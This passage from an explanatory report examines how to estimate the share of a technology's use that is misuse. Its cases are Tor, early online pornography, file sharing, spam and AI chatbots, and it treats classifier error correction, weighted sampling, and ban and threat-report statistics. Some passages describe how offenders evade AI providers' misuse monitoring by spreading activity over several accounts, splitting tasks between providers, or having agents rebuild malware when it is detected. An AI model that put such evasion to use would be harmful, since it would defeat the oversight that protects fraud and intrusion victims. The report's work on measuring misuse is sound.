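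This is good evidence that many people searching on Tor want abuse material, and it doesn't depend on directory look-ups. But it does not give a misuse share, because the researchers decided how often each theme appeared. The low figure for drugs may also be misleading, since regular buyers already know their market's address and don't need to search. The experiment also counts attempts rather than people, and some visitors must have tried repeatedly, because the abuse forum had more login attempts than solved puzzles.

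### Counting people

These figures leave out most Tor users. The Register's *Dark web doesn't exist, says Tor's Dingledine* (2017) reports Dingledine's estimate that 3% of Tor users connect to hidden services. In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) used data from the relays where users enter the network and put the share at 6.7% for an average country on an average day. The share was 7.8% in countries that the think tank Freedom House rates as free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free, where more people need Tor to get around censorship.

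Jardine and colleagues treat visits to hidden services as probably harmful and visits to ordinary websites as probably benign. But Facebook runs a hidden service for people in countries that block it, and a fraudster can use Tor to log in to somebody's account at an ordinary bank, so the true share of misuse could be above or below 6.7%. Lindner, in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, accepts that the division is imperfect but argues that most visits to hidden services are for things that are bad for society. The 6.7% may also differ from the share of all users if it is an average that gives every country equal weight, because Lindner finds unusually high figures in some small countries with few Tor users, such as New Zealand and Liechtenstein.

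The total number of Tor users is also uncertain. The Tor Project estimated about 2 million a day, whereas Mani and colleagues estimated about 8 million. Their count of the internet addresses people connected from ranged from under 7 million to over 11 million, depending on how many entry relays they assumed each user contacts. A researcher who took the number of hidden-service users from one method and the total from another could easily get a share wrong by a factor of four.

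Cloudflare, which protects ordinary websites from attack, reports in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests reaching its customers through Tor were malicious. Most of the requests it counted were automated, and one person with a script can send more requests in an hour than thousands of readers send in a day.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Classified hidden sites that were illicit | 57% | Moore and Rid, via Motherboard |
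| The same sites, out of all live sites found | 30% | Calculated from the same data |
| Hidden sites devoted to abuse | 2% | Owen and Savage |
| Look-ups of surviving, classified sites that were for abuse sites | over 80% | Owen and Savage |
| Users who visit any hidden service in a day | 3–7% | The Register; Jardine and colleagues |
| Tor traffic that goes to hidden services | 1.5% | Mathewson's post |
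| Requests from Tor to Cloudflare's customers that were malicious | 94% | Cloudflare |

The majority and small-minority figures can both be right. Some people who heard about Owen's talk took it to mean that 80% of all Tor traffic was child abuse material, which is impossible if hidden services carry only 1.5% of the traffic. The share of users is the most relevant figure in the table for deciding whether to block Tor altogether. The look-ups and the fake forums, despite their faults, are more informative for a decision about hidden services alone.

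These measurements cannot show whether misuse of Tor rose or fell as the network grew. For example, the figure of 3% of users comes from a remark at a conference, while the later figure of 6.7% comes from a study that used a different method.

### Online pornography in 1995

Mathewson compared the coverage of Owen's talk to an earlier scare. In June 1995, Time magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn" based on research by Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. *JournoPorn* (Godwin, 1995) quotes the story's main claims, that Rimm's team had surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips, and that pornography made up 83.5% of the pictures in certain groups on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. The 83.5% applied only to groups where people posted images.

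Most of Rimm's data came from 68 adult bulletin boards, dial-up services that sold pornography and were separate from Usenet. Godwin, a lawyer for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, pointed out that readers would naturally assume the 917,410 items came from Usenet. According to R Street's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*, he likened Rimm's approach to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to an ordinary chain of bookshops.

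Time's article also included figures that put the 83.5% in context. Pornographic images made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3% of internet traffic. This estimate is rough because the first figure counts messages and the second counts data, and a picture takes up far more data than a paragraph of text. But even if the true share was ten times as high, it would have been about 3%, far below 83.5%.

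Few people could have noticed this before publication, because Rimm's paper appeared in a student-edited law journal and, under an arrangement with Time, nobody outside the two publications could read it in advance. Godwin asked to see it and was refused. He later sent a copy to Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt who studied how people used the internet. In Hoffman and Novak (1995), *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*, she and her husband, Tom Novak, criticised Rimm for generalising from adult bulletin boards to the whole "information superhighway". By then the television programme Nightline had featured the study in a debate about a bill to restrict sexual material online.

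Most of the pornography was legal for adults, so even an accurate count would not have measured the share of misuse in the strict sense. The 83.5% figure could also mislead anyone looking for trends. A later survey of the whole web would have found a far lower share, which would have looked like a dramatic fall even if only the denominator had changed.

### File sharing

People use file-sharing systems to download films, music and software from one another's computers. In January 2010 Sauhard Sahi, a student at Princeton University, and the computer scientist Ed Felten published a census of files available through BitTorrent, the most popular such system. They randomly sampled 1,021 files from a part of the network that works without a central index. Ten of the files, about 1%, seemed likely not to infringe copyright.

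Felten cautioned that the sample gave every available file the same weight, including files nobody had ever downloaded, so it did not measure what people were downloading. Suppose that a network offers 990 infringing films, each downloaded ten times, and ten free software packages, each downloaded 1,000 times. Infringing files are 99% of the supply, but the ratio k from the Tor example is 0.01, and they account for just under half of the downloads. In practice, popular films may well have had more downloads than most lawful files, in which case the infringing share of use was higher than 99%.

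The amount of material available on a network is useful for setting policy on what the network may host, but it is a bad basis for estimating harm or lost sales, because a copy of a film that nobody watches does no damage.

### Email spam

Spam is the clearest case of misuse taking up a larger share of a technology's use as adoption grew. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial messages made up over half of all email, up from about 7% in 2001. The filtering company MessageLabs put spam at close to 90% of email in 2010. The share has since fallen, to about 47% in 2024 according to the security company Kaspersky. Each company counts the messages arriving at its own customers' servers and defines spam in its own way, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the rise is too large to be explained by changes in method.

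Spammers send so many messages because each additional one costs them almost nothing. In 2008 a team of Californian computer scientists infiltrated a botnet and watched it send nearly 350 million advertisements for an online pharmacy, which led to 28 attempted purchases. A spammer using other people's infected computers could make a profit at that rate, whereas postage would bankrupt an advertiser who sent the same advertisements by mail. Every new email user was also another possible customer.

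The share of senders who were spammers must have been far lower than the share of messages that were spam. If an ordinary person sends 20 messages a day, a spammer who sends 10 million a day sends as many messages as half a million ordinary people. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. It recovered over the following months as the spammers found other hosts.

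Spam's share of messages also depends on whether they are counted before or after filtering. If 900 of every 1,000 messages are spam and a filter stops 99% of the spam, nine spam messages and 100 lawful ones get through. Spam is then 90% of messages sent and 8% of those that reach the inbox. A spammer who wants to reach as many people as before the filter has to send 100 times as many messages, so better filters can raise spam's share of messages sent even as people see less of it.

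### When the share falls, rises or levels off

A misuse share falls when legitimate use grows faster than misuse. That is most likely when something outside the technology limits how much each offender can do. For example, a drug buyer needs money and a dealer with stock, however easy payment becomes. Lawful users also need a reason to join. Speculation drew them to Bitcoin, and the illegal share of transactions fell.

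Lawful users had much less reason to adopt hidden services. People can usually read the news on the ordinary web, while a drug vendor gains a lot from concealing a site's location. In his 2014 reply, Mathewson wrote that the system was hard to use, so its early adopters were people with extreme needs. He hoped that personal blogs and private messaging would bring in others. If such uses remain rare, the criminal share of hidden-service use can stay high indefinitely.

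Spam shows when to expect misuse to rise as a share of use. One spammer could send many more messages at almost no cost, wider adoption of email supplied more targets, and the share was measured by counting attempts, nearly all of which failed. The share stopped rising when defenders made extra attempts less profitable by filtering messages and shutting down botnets. Lawful senders probably also held the share down by automating their own receipts, newsletters and alerts.

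The same technology can meet both sets of conditions, depending on the unit counted. Suppose a messaging service has 990 lawful users, who send ten messages each, and ten spammers, who send 1,000 each. A year later it has 9,980 lawful users, who still send ten messages each, and 20 spammers, who now send 10,000 each. The misuse share of users has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, while the misuse share of messages has risen from 50% to 67%.

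Some misuse of AI is limited by human time, and some is automated. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a single fraud still needs time to carry it out, so growth in lawful users would reduce the misuse share. An AI agent that writes and sends scam messages by itself is more like a botnet, because its operator can increase the number of attempts far faster than ordinary people increase their use. The share of AI users who are criminals could therefore fall while the share of AI-written messages that are scams rises. Counts of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people, again measure supply and not viewing, since a thousand files that nobody watches count the same as a thousand that millions of people see.

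## Sampling and classifying AI conversations

The researchers who counted Tor sites and shared files could study only what they could reach. A company that runs a hosted chatbot can do better by drawing a random sample from all conversations on its service. To estimate the misuse share, it would have people or a model label each sampled conversation as misuse or legitimate, correct the estimate for labelling mistakes, and report it with an uncertainty range.

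### Sample size and units

If 0.1% of conversations are misuse, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one such conversation on average, and 37% of samples that size will contain none. Finding none still sets an upper limit on the share. If the share is p, the chance that n random conversations include no misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Zero cases in 1,000 conversations therefore rules out shares above about 0.3%, but not a share of 0.1% or 0.2%.

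If ten conversations in a sample of 10,000 are misuse, the 95% interval for the misuse rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing that to within a tenth of the true value would take about 380,000 conversations. Few companies would pay people to read that many, but a model can process them cheaply. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic uses to summarise and group conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and puts the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

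The company must also decide whether to sample conversations or messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which accompanies its public statistics on ChatGPT use, describes a sample that gives every message an equal chance of selection. An earlier study had picked one message from each sampled conversation, and the two methods gave somewhat different results. The difference could be larger for misuse if harmful conversations tend to be much longer or shorter than others.

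The measured share of misuse also depends on whether refused requests are counted. If a chatbot refuses nine out of ten harmful requests, the share of conversations in which someone attempts misuse is ten times the share in which the chatbot helps with it. Both figures are useful, as with spam before and after filtering, but a company has to say which one it is reporting.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

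A classifier's sensitivity is the fraction of misuse that it flags. Its specificity is the fraction of legitimate conversations that it leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. If q is the share of all conversations that it flags, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is misuse that the classifier catches and the second is legitimate use that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

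p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a million conversations, of which 0.1% are misuse, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Misuse | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, eleven times the true share, and 92% of those it flags are legitimate. With the right error rates, the formula gives the true share, (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.1%. But if the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.9%, the corrected estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%, and if it believes the rate is 1.1%, the estimate falls just below zero. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the company believes sensitivity is 80% when it is actually 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.11%.

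Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 legitimate conversations with reliable labels. Even then, the share of misuse, corrected for false positives, could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%.

Pinterest, an image-sharing website, faces the same difficulty. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the company estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Because errors push the estimate upward when violations are this rare, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have checked it.

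Published error rates for AI classifiers are far too high for this. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked several general-purpose models to decide whether prompts were harmful. The last column below applies their results to traffic in which 0.1% of requests are misuse.

| Model used as a classifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share it would flag |
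|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

The flagged share would vary eightfold between models for the same amount of misuse. These models are old, and the benchmark's prompts are not a random sample of real requests. But newer models also disagree. Dobi and colleagues found that, on one of Pinterest's policies, the false-positive rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro was six percentage points higher than that of GPT-5.4. The test set probably contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

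### Using risk scores to choose the sample

Pinterest gets around the rarity of violations by sampling risky items more often and then undoing the effect of that choice in the calculation. Each item receives a weight

w = C^ν × (r^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views the item received that day and r is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight, and the company sets both to 1. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a very low score has some chance of selection. An item that has no score yet gets a typical one, so new content stays in the sample.

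An item's chance of selection on each draw, π, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Dobi and colleagues then estimate the share of views that went to violating content as

Σ(C × Y / π) / Σ(C / π)

where both sums run over the sampled items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π means that an item with a tenth of the chance of being picked counts ten times as much when it is picked. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, so its provider could leave C out, or use the number of messages instead.

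Suppose the provider accurately labels 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations from the million in the table above. It will find about 413 cases of misuse in the flagged group, each representing 2.2 conversations, which gives a total of 900. It will most likely find none in the unflagged group, where the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 600 missed cases. The estimate is 0.09%, with a range of roughly 0.08% to 0.15%, which is much narrower than the range from 10,000 conversations drawn at random. Ignoring the weights would give 4%, about forty times too high.

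The labels still have to be very accurate. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents about 198 others, so a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark five as misuse and add 990 conversations to the estimate, doubling it. People can recheck every unflagged conversation marked as misuse because there are so few. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling, and experts review the violations that most affect an estimate when it changes unexpectedly.

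The enforcement classifier's scores can safely influence how likely an item is to be sampled, but they should not determine which items are eligible. If the provider in the example sampled only flagged conversations, it would never find the 100 cases that the classifier misses. If it then made the classifier less strict, so that it caught 600 cases instead of 900, measured misuse would fall by a third even though users had not changed their behaviour. A new type of scam that the classifier did not recognise would not appear in the figures. For the same reason, Pinterest does not use classifier scores as labels.

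Over a year of daily runs, weighting by risk multiplied the fraction of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11, depending on the policy. When Dobi and colleagues simulated risk scores that were much worse at separating violations from other content, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the interval. It became almost three times as wide when γ was raised from 1 to 4, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

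Pinterest keeps the actual percentages confidential, so the paper shows that a company can measure a rare kind of misuse every day without disclosing how common it is. Dobi and colleagues also found that the estimates correlated only weakly with user reports. Reports would be even less useful for a chatbot, since often the only person who sees a harmful conversation is the one who started it.

### Usage studies by Anthropic and OpenAI

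Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a random sample of a million conversations from the free and paid personal versions of Claude. For each conversation, a model summarises what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. The most common task, building web and mobile applications, accounted for over 10% of conversations. The study does not report what share of the conversations was misuse.

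Anthropic did not design Clio to estimate the share of use that is misuse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. That is accurate enough to measure a use that makes up 10% of the total, but too inaccurate to measure a misuse share of 0.1%, which is one-sixtieth of the error rate. To protect privacy, the usage analysis also discards groups that contain too few accounts, which would remove many rare kinds of misuse. Anthropic drops this rule when it runs Clio for safety purposes.

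The safety results are more useful for judging classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the two correlated at 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

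Sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of misuse. If every conversation in those two groups broke the rules and users switched from novels to role-play, the number of flags would fall by about half while misuse stayed the same. A correction that uses one overall sensitivity would then wrongly show a decline. The comparison may also miss errors, because Tamkin and colleagues treat one model's ratings as the truth, and the classifiers may make the same mistakes as that model.

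Anthropic's later studies, the Economic Index series, are about work. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from 5 to 12 February. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) switched to sampling every day and sorted conversations by purpose (work, personal or coursework) and by more than 30 kinds of output. Its main results do not include a misuse share, but they show that a single week may be unrepresentative. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Scams that follow the tax calendar could be just as concentrated.

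OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), classified a representative sample of conversations from personal accounts and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. OpenAI has since published regular updates. The latest, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September 2026 and sorts them by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a feeling. Neither the study's summary nor the latest update reports what share of use is misuse.

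Even with a misuse category, this sample would have missed much of the misuse. In the edition covering July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI excluded deleted conversations, as well as messages from banned or deactivated accounts, from users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and from people who gave their age as under 18. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they can make misuse look much rarer than it is. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are misuse and that 800 of them come from accounts that OpenAI later bans. Excluding those 800 lowers the share from 0.1% to 0.02%. People with something to hide may also be more likely to delete conversations or opt out.

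### A published estimate of rare conversations

OpenAI has published shares for another sensitive and rare kind of use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
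| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

None of this is misuse, but a provider could report fraud or malware in the same form. OpenAI states the unit and the period, gives figures for both users and messages, and notes that some people appear in more than one row. It warns that the figures may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It also explains that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful fraction of these conversations.

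In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. Dividing one by the other therefore would not show how many such messages each person sends.

The estimates are published without a range or the error rates needed to calculate one. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied 0.15% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the system detects 90% of the users it is looking for but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the corrected share is 0.06%, or about 450,000 people. If OpenAI has already made such a correction, 1.2 million may be right. Outsiders could judge which figure is closer if OpenAI published the system's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the size of the sample that people checked.

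False positives are also harder to control when the unit is a user. If one flagged message is enough to mark a user, and the chance of wrongly flagging a message is f, the chance of wrongly marking a user who sends m messages is 1 − (1 − f)^m. With 20 messages a week and an f of 0.01%, this chance is 0.2%, which is higher than OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. A provider that counts misusers instead of messages therefore needs a lower error rate per message, or a second check before it marks a user.

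### Public conversation logs

Outsiders can analyse conversations directly only when people have agreed to share them. The best-known collections are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), WildChat's creators offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to collect transcripts. The latest version, WildChat-4.8M, covers April 2023 to July 2025 and includes automated moderation results for the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations held in 2023 on a website where visitors could try models from different developers and compare their answers.

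When the collections first came out, automated filters flagged about 10% of users' messages in WildChat and about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both figures are now dated, and neither measured the share of AI use that is misuse, because the filters looked for sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, much of which is lawful, and had no category for fraud. WildChat's figure counts messages that either of two filters flagged, while LMSYS-Chat-1M's counts conversations that a single filter flagged. Nobody corrected either figure for false positives in the way described above.

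The people in the samples were also unusual. Someone planning a crime might avoid a service that publishes its transcripts, but free access without a personal account could attract people who want to write things that would get them banned elsewhere. It is not clear which effect is larger. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat had many requests for prompts to use with image generators, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations testing models' abilities and limits. Testers often ask for something harmful to see whether the model will refuse, and their requests might make up much of the flagged share.

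The newer research on these logs is mostly about ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* sorts 37,845 WildChat conversations by topics such as writing and technical help. Another paper from September 2026, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), studies conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its classifier labels users as asking, doing or expressing, and reached a kappa of 0.55 in validation. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. When the classifier labelled a conversation as expressing, it was right only 35% of the time. Detecting that someone plans to commit fraud should be harder than detecting that they are expressing a feeling, since people have more reason to disguise fraud.

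Providers also use the public logs. OpenAI's researchers do not read private messages, so they tested their usage classifiers by comparing the classifiers' labels with people's labels on WildChat conversations. This is a sensible way to check topics, but the error rates may differ on ChatGPT. If the false-positive rate were 0.9% on WildChat but 1% on ChatGPT, the corrected misuse share in the earlier example would double. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring their labeller's errors on a random part of the same sample they use for the estimate.

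### Hidden intent and divided tasks

All these corrections treat an expert's label as the truth, but the expert reads the same text as the classifier. If a company's security team asks for a fake phishing email to train its staff, and a criminal asks for one to steal passwords, the two conversations may be identical. Suppose a sample contains 100 such requests, 30 of them from criminals. A labelling rule based on the text will count either all 100 as misuse or none. The provider could report the share of misuse both ways, which would at least show how much the estimate depends on the rule.

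Other misuse looks like ordinary use. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed the accounts. Labelling a random sample of conversations one at a time would have classified all of this as legitimate use, even with no labelling errors.

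Let v be the fraction of misuse that a careful reader could recognise from one conversation. Even after correcting for labelling errors, the method estimates v × p rather than p, the true share of misuse. If v is 25%, a true share of 0.4% appears as 0.1%. A larger sample does not help, because the hidden cases still count as legitimate use.

Reading more of each user's activity would raise v. OpenAI's usage classifiers are given at most ten earlier messages from the same conversation, each cut to 5,000 characters, so they would miss a purpose that the user revealed in another conversation. A provider could instead draw a random sample of accounts and examine all their activity over a month. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar design for estimating how many Pinterest users see harmful content, but leave the details to future work. For a chatbot, this design would intrude more on privacy,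 since most of the accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

As the use of AI agents grows, labellers have fewer of the user's own words to read in each session, but they can see which files the agent opened and which commands it ran. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt.

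Offenders can evade account-level checks by using several accounts. If a provider counts an account as misuse once it has three suspicious conversations, someone who spreads ten evenly over five accounts is not counted. Shared accounts can instead lead a provider to overcount misuse. Anthropic found accounts that were reselling access to Claude to multiple customers, and a single offender among them could make all the others' conversations look like misuse.

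Splitting a task between companies hides it more thoroughly, because no provider can sample another's conversations. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators, and accounts that asked for help with phishing, malware, and automating tasks through DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. If a scammer has one chatbot translate customer-service messages and another turn them into threats, the first provider may record only lawful translation, while the second sees the threats but not how many languages they will be sent in. No provider's sample includes the steps a scammer carries out on a privately run model.

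## Account bans, threat reports and incident databases

AI companies could estimate what share of use is misuse by sampling conversations, but they mostly publish the number of accounts they have banned and reports on particular offenders. Both include only misuse that the companies have already caught.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes ban counts every six months on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices. The table's figures up to December 2025 come from Anthropic (February 2025), Anthropic (August 2025) and Anthropic (January 2026). The 2026 figures come from the hub's July edition, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

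| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The editions covering 2025 do not give the number of accounts in use, so readers cannot calculate the share of accounts banned. That share would also be hard to interpret. If Claude had 200 million accounts, 11.4 million bans would be 5.7% of them, but one offender can open thousands of accounts, and a six-month count of bans includes accounts that existed for only a day.

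In early 2026 Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those that people contested. If uncontested bans were wrong just as often, Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. If the reversed bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of all bans were wrong. The true error rate is probably between 0.4% and 10.6%, because people whose accounts were lawful have more reason to appeal, though reviewers may also uphold some wrongful bans.

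The low success rate of appeals is consistent with most bans being correct, though 新智元 treats it as a sign that Anthropic bans people indiscriminately. The rise in that rate is more informative. It tripled between late 2025 and early 2026, while the fraction of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became more lenient.

None of these percentages is a false-positive rate, which would need the number of legitimate accounts as its denominator.

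### Counts that rise with enforcement

The number of accounts a company bans depends on the share of misuse it detects as well as on how much misuse there is. Suppose 100,000 accounts are used for misuse and the company catches 20% of them. If a new classifier raises this to 50%, bans of offenders rise from 20,000 to 50,000 even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Hiring more investigators has the same effect.

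Anthropic's child-safety figures may show this happening. The company reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic described using hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. For the second, it also lists classifiers, which can recognise images that are not in any database. More users or more abuse could also have contributed to the eightfold rise. The hub doesn't give the number of uploads or the number found by each method, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

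The rules that a ban enforces may have widened too. The August 2025 edition mentions only breaches of the Usage Policy. The January 2026 edition adds breaches of the terms of service and of the Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. A student doing homework in an unsupported country can therefore end up in the same total as a ransomware gang, much as sanctions turned ordinary customers of Garantex into illicit ones. (The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing.)

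Faster detection also raises the number of bans when offenders replace the accounts they lose. Suppose a reseller always has one account open. If the company takes 30 days to find each account, it bans about six in half a year, but if it takes three days, it bans about 60, even though the reseller uses the service just as much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real cases of replacement. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The report also describes identity checks for suspicious accounts and bans for those that fail. Such measures may explain part of the jump to 11.4 million bans, but the published totals do not show how much.

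Using police seizures to identify offenders has the same weakness. The seizures that Foley and colleagues used reflect the FBI's interest in Silk Road as much as they reflect who was using bitcoin for crime. But the seized coins stayed visible on a public ledger, so researchers could see who their owners had traded with. Outsiders have no such record for a banned account. A company can also ban an account without going to court, so the standard of proof can be much lower and the number of bans much larger.

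The provider could use its own bans as a seed sample for detection-controlled estimation. The launch date of a new classifier would be a better instrument than most of those available for bitcoin, because the launch changes who gets caught but, at least at first, has little effect on who offends.

### Threat reports

The longer reports describe selected offenders in detail. Anthropic's September 2026 edition covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the cases for being notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". In one, a Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. In another, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang broke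 into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These are counts of victims and targets, and dividing them by Claude's total use would make little sense. But they show that a number of accounts too small to notice in any percentage of users can affect hundreds of organisations.

OpenAI publishes cases in a similar way. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) listed seven operations, including scams and covert influence campaigns. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a banned "cluster" of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a fake think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October with one Russian and one Iranian operation. The change from seven operations to one and then two reflects when OpenAI published, not a trend in misuse. The operations can also range in size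 from one person with three accounts to an office with hundreds.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the group's own research, activity on Google's Gemini chatbot, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A later edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of other companies' tools. Gemini's total use would therefore be the wrong denominator for these cases, even if Google published it.

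Microsoft's main publication, the *Digital Defense Report 2026*, has an even wider subject, cyber threats in general, and is dated July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Counting the attacks in it that involved AI would give an estimate of AI's share of attacks, which could be high even if almost nobody who uses AI attacks anyone.

### Misuse that becomes news

Researchers outside the companies have mostly relied on journalists. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024), by a team largely from Google, analysed about 200 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Manipulating a person's likeness, as in deepfakes, was among the most common tactics. The study is now mainly of historical use, and even for its own period it covers only what was reported. A fake video of a politician is visible to reporters and makes an obvious story, whereas a phishing email written by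 a chatbot looks like any other, and the victim may never know that AI was involved.

Two databases collect such cases continuously. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database review submitted reports, most of them news articles, and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather and classify news articles. Both databases include accidents and system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, so someone would have to remove those cases before using either total as a count of misuse.

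Grouping articles by incident keeps one famous deepfake from being counted 500 times, but the database still misses events that nobody wrote about. Suppose there are 1,000 voice-cloning frauds in a year when the technique is new, and journalists cover 5% of them. Two years later there are 4,000, but the story is familiar and journalists cover only 1%. The database's annual count would fall from 50 to 40 even though the number of frauds quadrupled. The database can also overstate growth if a shocking case leads reporters to look for similar ones.

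Novelty also affects which cases appear in company reports, since Anthropic selects cases partly because they are novel. A technique may disappear from the reports because offenders have abandoned it or because it has become routine. Incident databases and threat reports are useful for learning which kinds of misuse exist, but they provide almost no evidence of how common each kind is without an estimate of the chance that a case gets reported.

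### Whether distillation counts

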